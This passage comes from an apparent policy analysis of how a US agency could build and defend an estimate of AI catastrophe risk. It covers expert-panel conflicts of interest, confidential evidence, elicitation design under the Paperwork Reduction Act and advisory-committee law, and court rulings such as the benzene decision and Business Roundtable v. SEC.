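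Independence is a problem for all the estimates. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence data collection, analysis or reporting. The study has well over 100 co-authors, including many of the panellists, and some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. The five core researchers declare no competing interests and collected the panel's answers anonymously. These precautions make it harder for a panellist to influence the results for personal gain, but they don't make the panel representative.

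Jackson and colleagues' critique of AI risk models also shares four of its eleven authors with the Delphi study, including Malcolm Murray, who worked on the cyber model. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds work to reduce risks from AI, has funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. These ties do not show that the estimates are biased, but an agency should not treat agreement among these sources as independent confirmation.

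Developers have the most direct financial interest, which can bias their assessments in either direction. A finding of low risk allows a company to release its model, while a finding of dangerous capability advertises how powerful the model is and might support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Outsiders usually see only part of the evidence. An agency could use developers' test results as evidence about capabilities, but it would need another source for the probability of a catastrophe.

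If confidentiality prevents an agency from publishing data, the 2002 guidelines require it to run "especially rigorous robustness checks" and still disclose its data sources, methods and assumptions. OMB suggests letting a qualified outsider repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality rules. Its example is the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of two studies linking air pollution to deaths, which are part of the evidence behind EPA's estimates for fine particles. A developer could give independent analysts similar access to its test records.

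Classified evidence is harder to handle because the public cannot comment on it. The peer-review bulletin exempts some national-security information when review would interfere with secrecy, but an agency that based its whole baseline on such evidence would be asking the public to take the estimate on trust. The agency would do better to build the main estimate from public evidence, then have reviewers with security clearances state whether the classified evidence supports a higher or lower figure.

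### What an agency's own elicitation would need

An agency could avoid many of these weaknesses by running its own elicitation. EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), which does not set official policy, describes how to prepare, conduct and document one. It treats elicitation as a way to describe what experts currently know, including their uncertainty. An elicitation does not produce new evidence about the world.

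Before any expert answers, the agency should publish a protocol that fixes the endpoint, the questions, the evidence experts will see and the pooling method. Otherwise it could try several pooling methods and choose the one that made its rule pass. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, argues that regulatory analysis has lasted through several administrations because it rests on objective principles. She also insists on transparency about the assumptions behind uncertain estimates (Dudley 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*).

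Experts should also answer calibration questions that will resolve before the final rule, such as how large the losses from the year's largest cyberattack will be or how a planned laboratory trial will turn out. The 2025 order lists falsifiable hypotheses among the features of good science. Nobody can quickly falsify a forecast of 0.1% a year, but the public could check the experts' answers to these questions.

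OMB's conflict-of-interest rules for peer reviewers would be a sensible starting point for the panel. The bulletin requires agencies to examine reviewers' investments, employers, grants and consulting income. OMB accepts that agencies sometimes need an expert who has a conflict, and advises them to consider disclosing it. The agency should ask panel members about shares in AI companies and grants from organisations that campaign for or against AI regulation. It could then calculate the pooled estimate with and without the experts who have such ties.

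Peer reviewers must not have helped produce the work they review. Since the field is small, an agency that recruited most of the leading specialists for its panel might have few left to review the results. The agency should therefore choose the reviewers before it recruits the panel.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs OMB's approval to put identical questions to ten or more people outside the federal government, even if a contractor asks them. Approval requires two rounds of public notice and often takes six months or more. An agency could avoid this process by limiting the panel to nine experts, but so small a panel might over-represent one view. If the field were evenly split between two camps and the agency chose at random, there would be an 18% chance that one camp got at least seven of the nine places. If one camp estimated the probability at 1% and the other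 at 25%, a seven-to-two split would give a mean of 6.3% or 19.7%, depending on which camp had the majority.

Seeking approval is the better choice. Approval can last up to three years, so an agency could ask at the start for permission to question a larger panel several times as AI changes.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies when an agency sets up or uses an outside group to obtain collective advice. Such a group needs a charter, balanced membership and, in most cases, open meetings. A panel whose members each give their own probabilities, without agreeing on a recommendation, would normally fall outside the act. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover a peer-review panel that an EPA contractor had selected and managed.

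Even so, the agency should get legal advice before the panel meets. In 2025 environmental groups sued the Department of Energy under this act over a small group of scientists who had written a report questioning mainstream views on climate change. The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda* argues that the group structured its report to meet the gold-standard order, and describes a later court ruling as an obstacle to that approach. Following the order therefore does not protect an agency from a challenge to how it chose its experts.

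### How courts have treated uncertain risks

Executive Order 12866 creates no right to sue over a poor RIA. But the RIA is part of the record for the rule, and a court can strike down a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal authority.

The best-known case on uncertain risk is the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision. The Court set aside an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. A plurality of four justices said the agency first had to find that existing exposure posed a significant risk. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

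The plurality allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them, and did not require anything close to scientific certainty. This helps an agency that relies on expert judgement. However, the decision interpreted a workplace-safety law, and would bind an AI regulator only if that regulator's statute had a similar requirement.

Suppose an epidemic that kills 100,000 Americans has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year. Each American's risk of dying in one is then about 1 in 3.4 million a year, or 1 in 75,000 over a 45-year career, which falls between the plurality's two examples. An agency should also report the expected national loss, because the risk to one person doesn't show that the deaths would all come at once.

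In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. The court found that the Securities and Exchange Commission had framed costs and benefits inconsistently and had failed to support its predictions or respond to serious objections from commenters. Not every agency shares the commission's statutory duty to consider a rule's economic effects, but an AI regulator that used the tournament's 12% and ignored the superforecasters' 2.13% would invite the same criticism.

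The same court was more lenient in later decisions. In 2014 it held that the commission did not have to "measure the immeasurable" when it lacked the data to quantify a rule's benefits. In a 2012 case about lead paint, it upheld EPA's rule but warned that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relies on that analysis. Unless its statute requires a number, an agency may therefore be safer explaining why it can give only a range than publishing a precise hazard estimate it can't defend.

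Courts also tend to defer to agencies on difficult scientific predictions. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would release no radiation, saying that courts should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, but not to their reasonable findings of fact. A regulator's estimate of the hazard may therefore get more deference than its claim that an old statute lets it regulate AI.

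The Information Quality Act itself gives challengers little basis to sue. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a salt-industry lawsuit over government statements about sodium and blood pressure, holding that the act creates no legal right to accurate information. The federal appeals court in Washington observed in 2015 that almost every court to consider the question had reached a similar conclusion. By their own terms, the peer-review bulletin and the 2025 order also create no enforceable rights.

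A developer that disputed the baseline could still ask the agency to correct it. Under the 2019 memo, the agency must respond within 120 days unless the developer agrees to an extension, according to NIST (2019), the federal standards institute. The response must answer each data-quality argument and cite any peer review that considered the issue, according to the excerpts in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *OMB Improves Implementation of the Data Quality Act*. The agency should share a draft with OMB before responding. If the developer disagrees with the response, it can appeal within the agency.

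The peer-review bulletin can also matter indirectly in a lawsuit over the rule. An agency that relies on influential scientific information must certify in the rule's record that it followed the bulletin and the information-quality guidelines. If it certified compliance for a baseline that no outside specialist had reviewed, challengers could cite the false certification as evidence that the agency acted arbitrarily.
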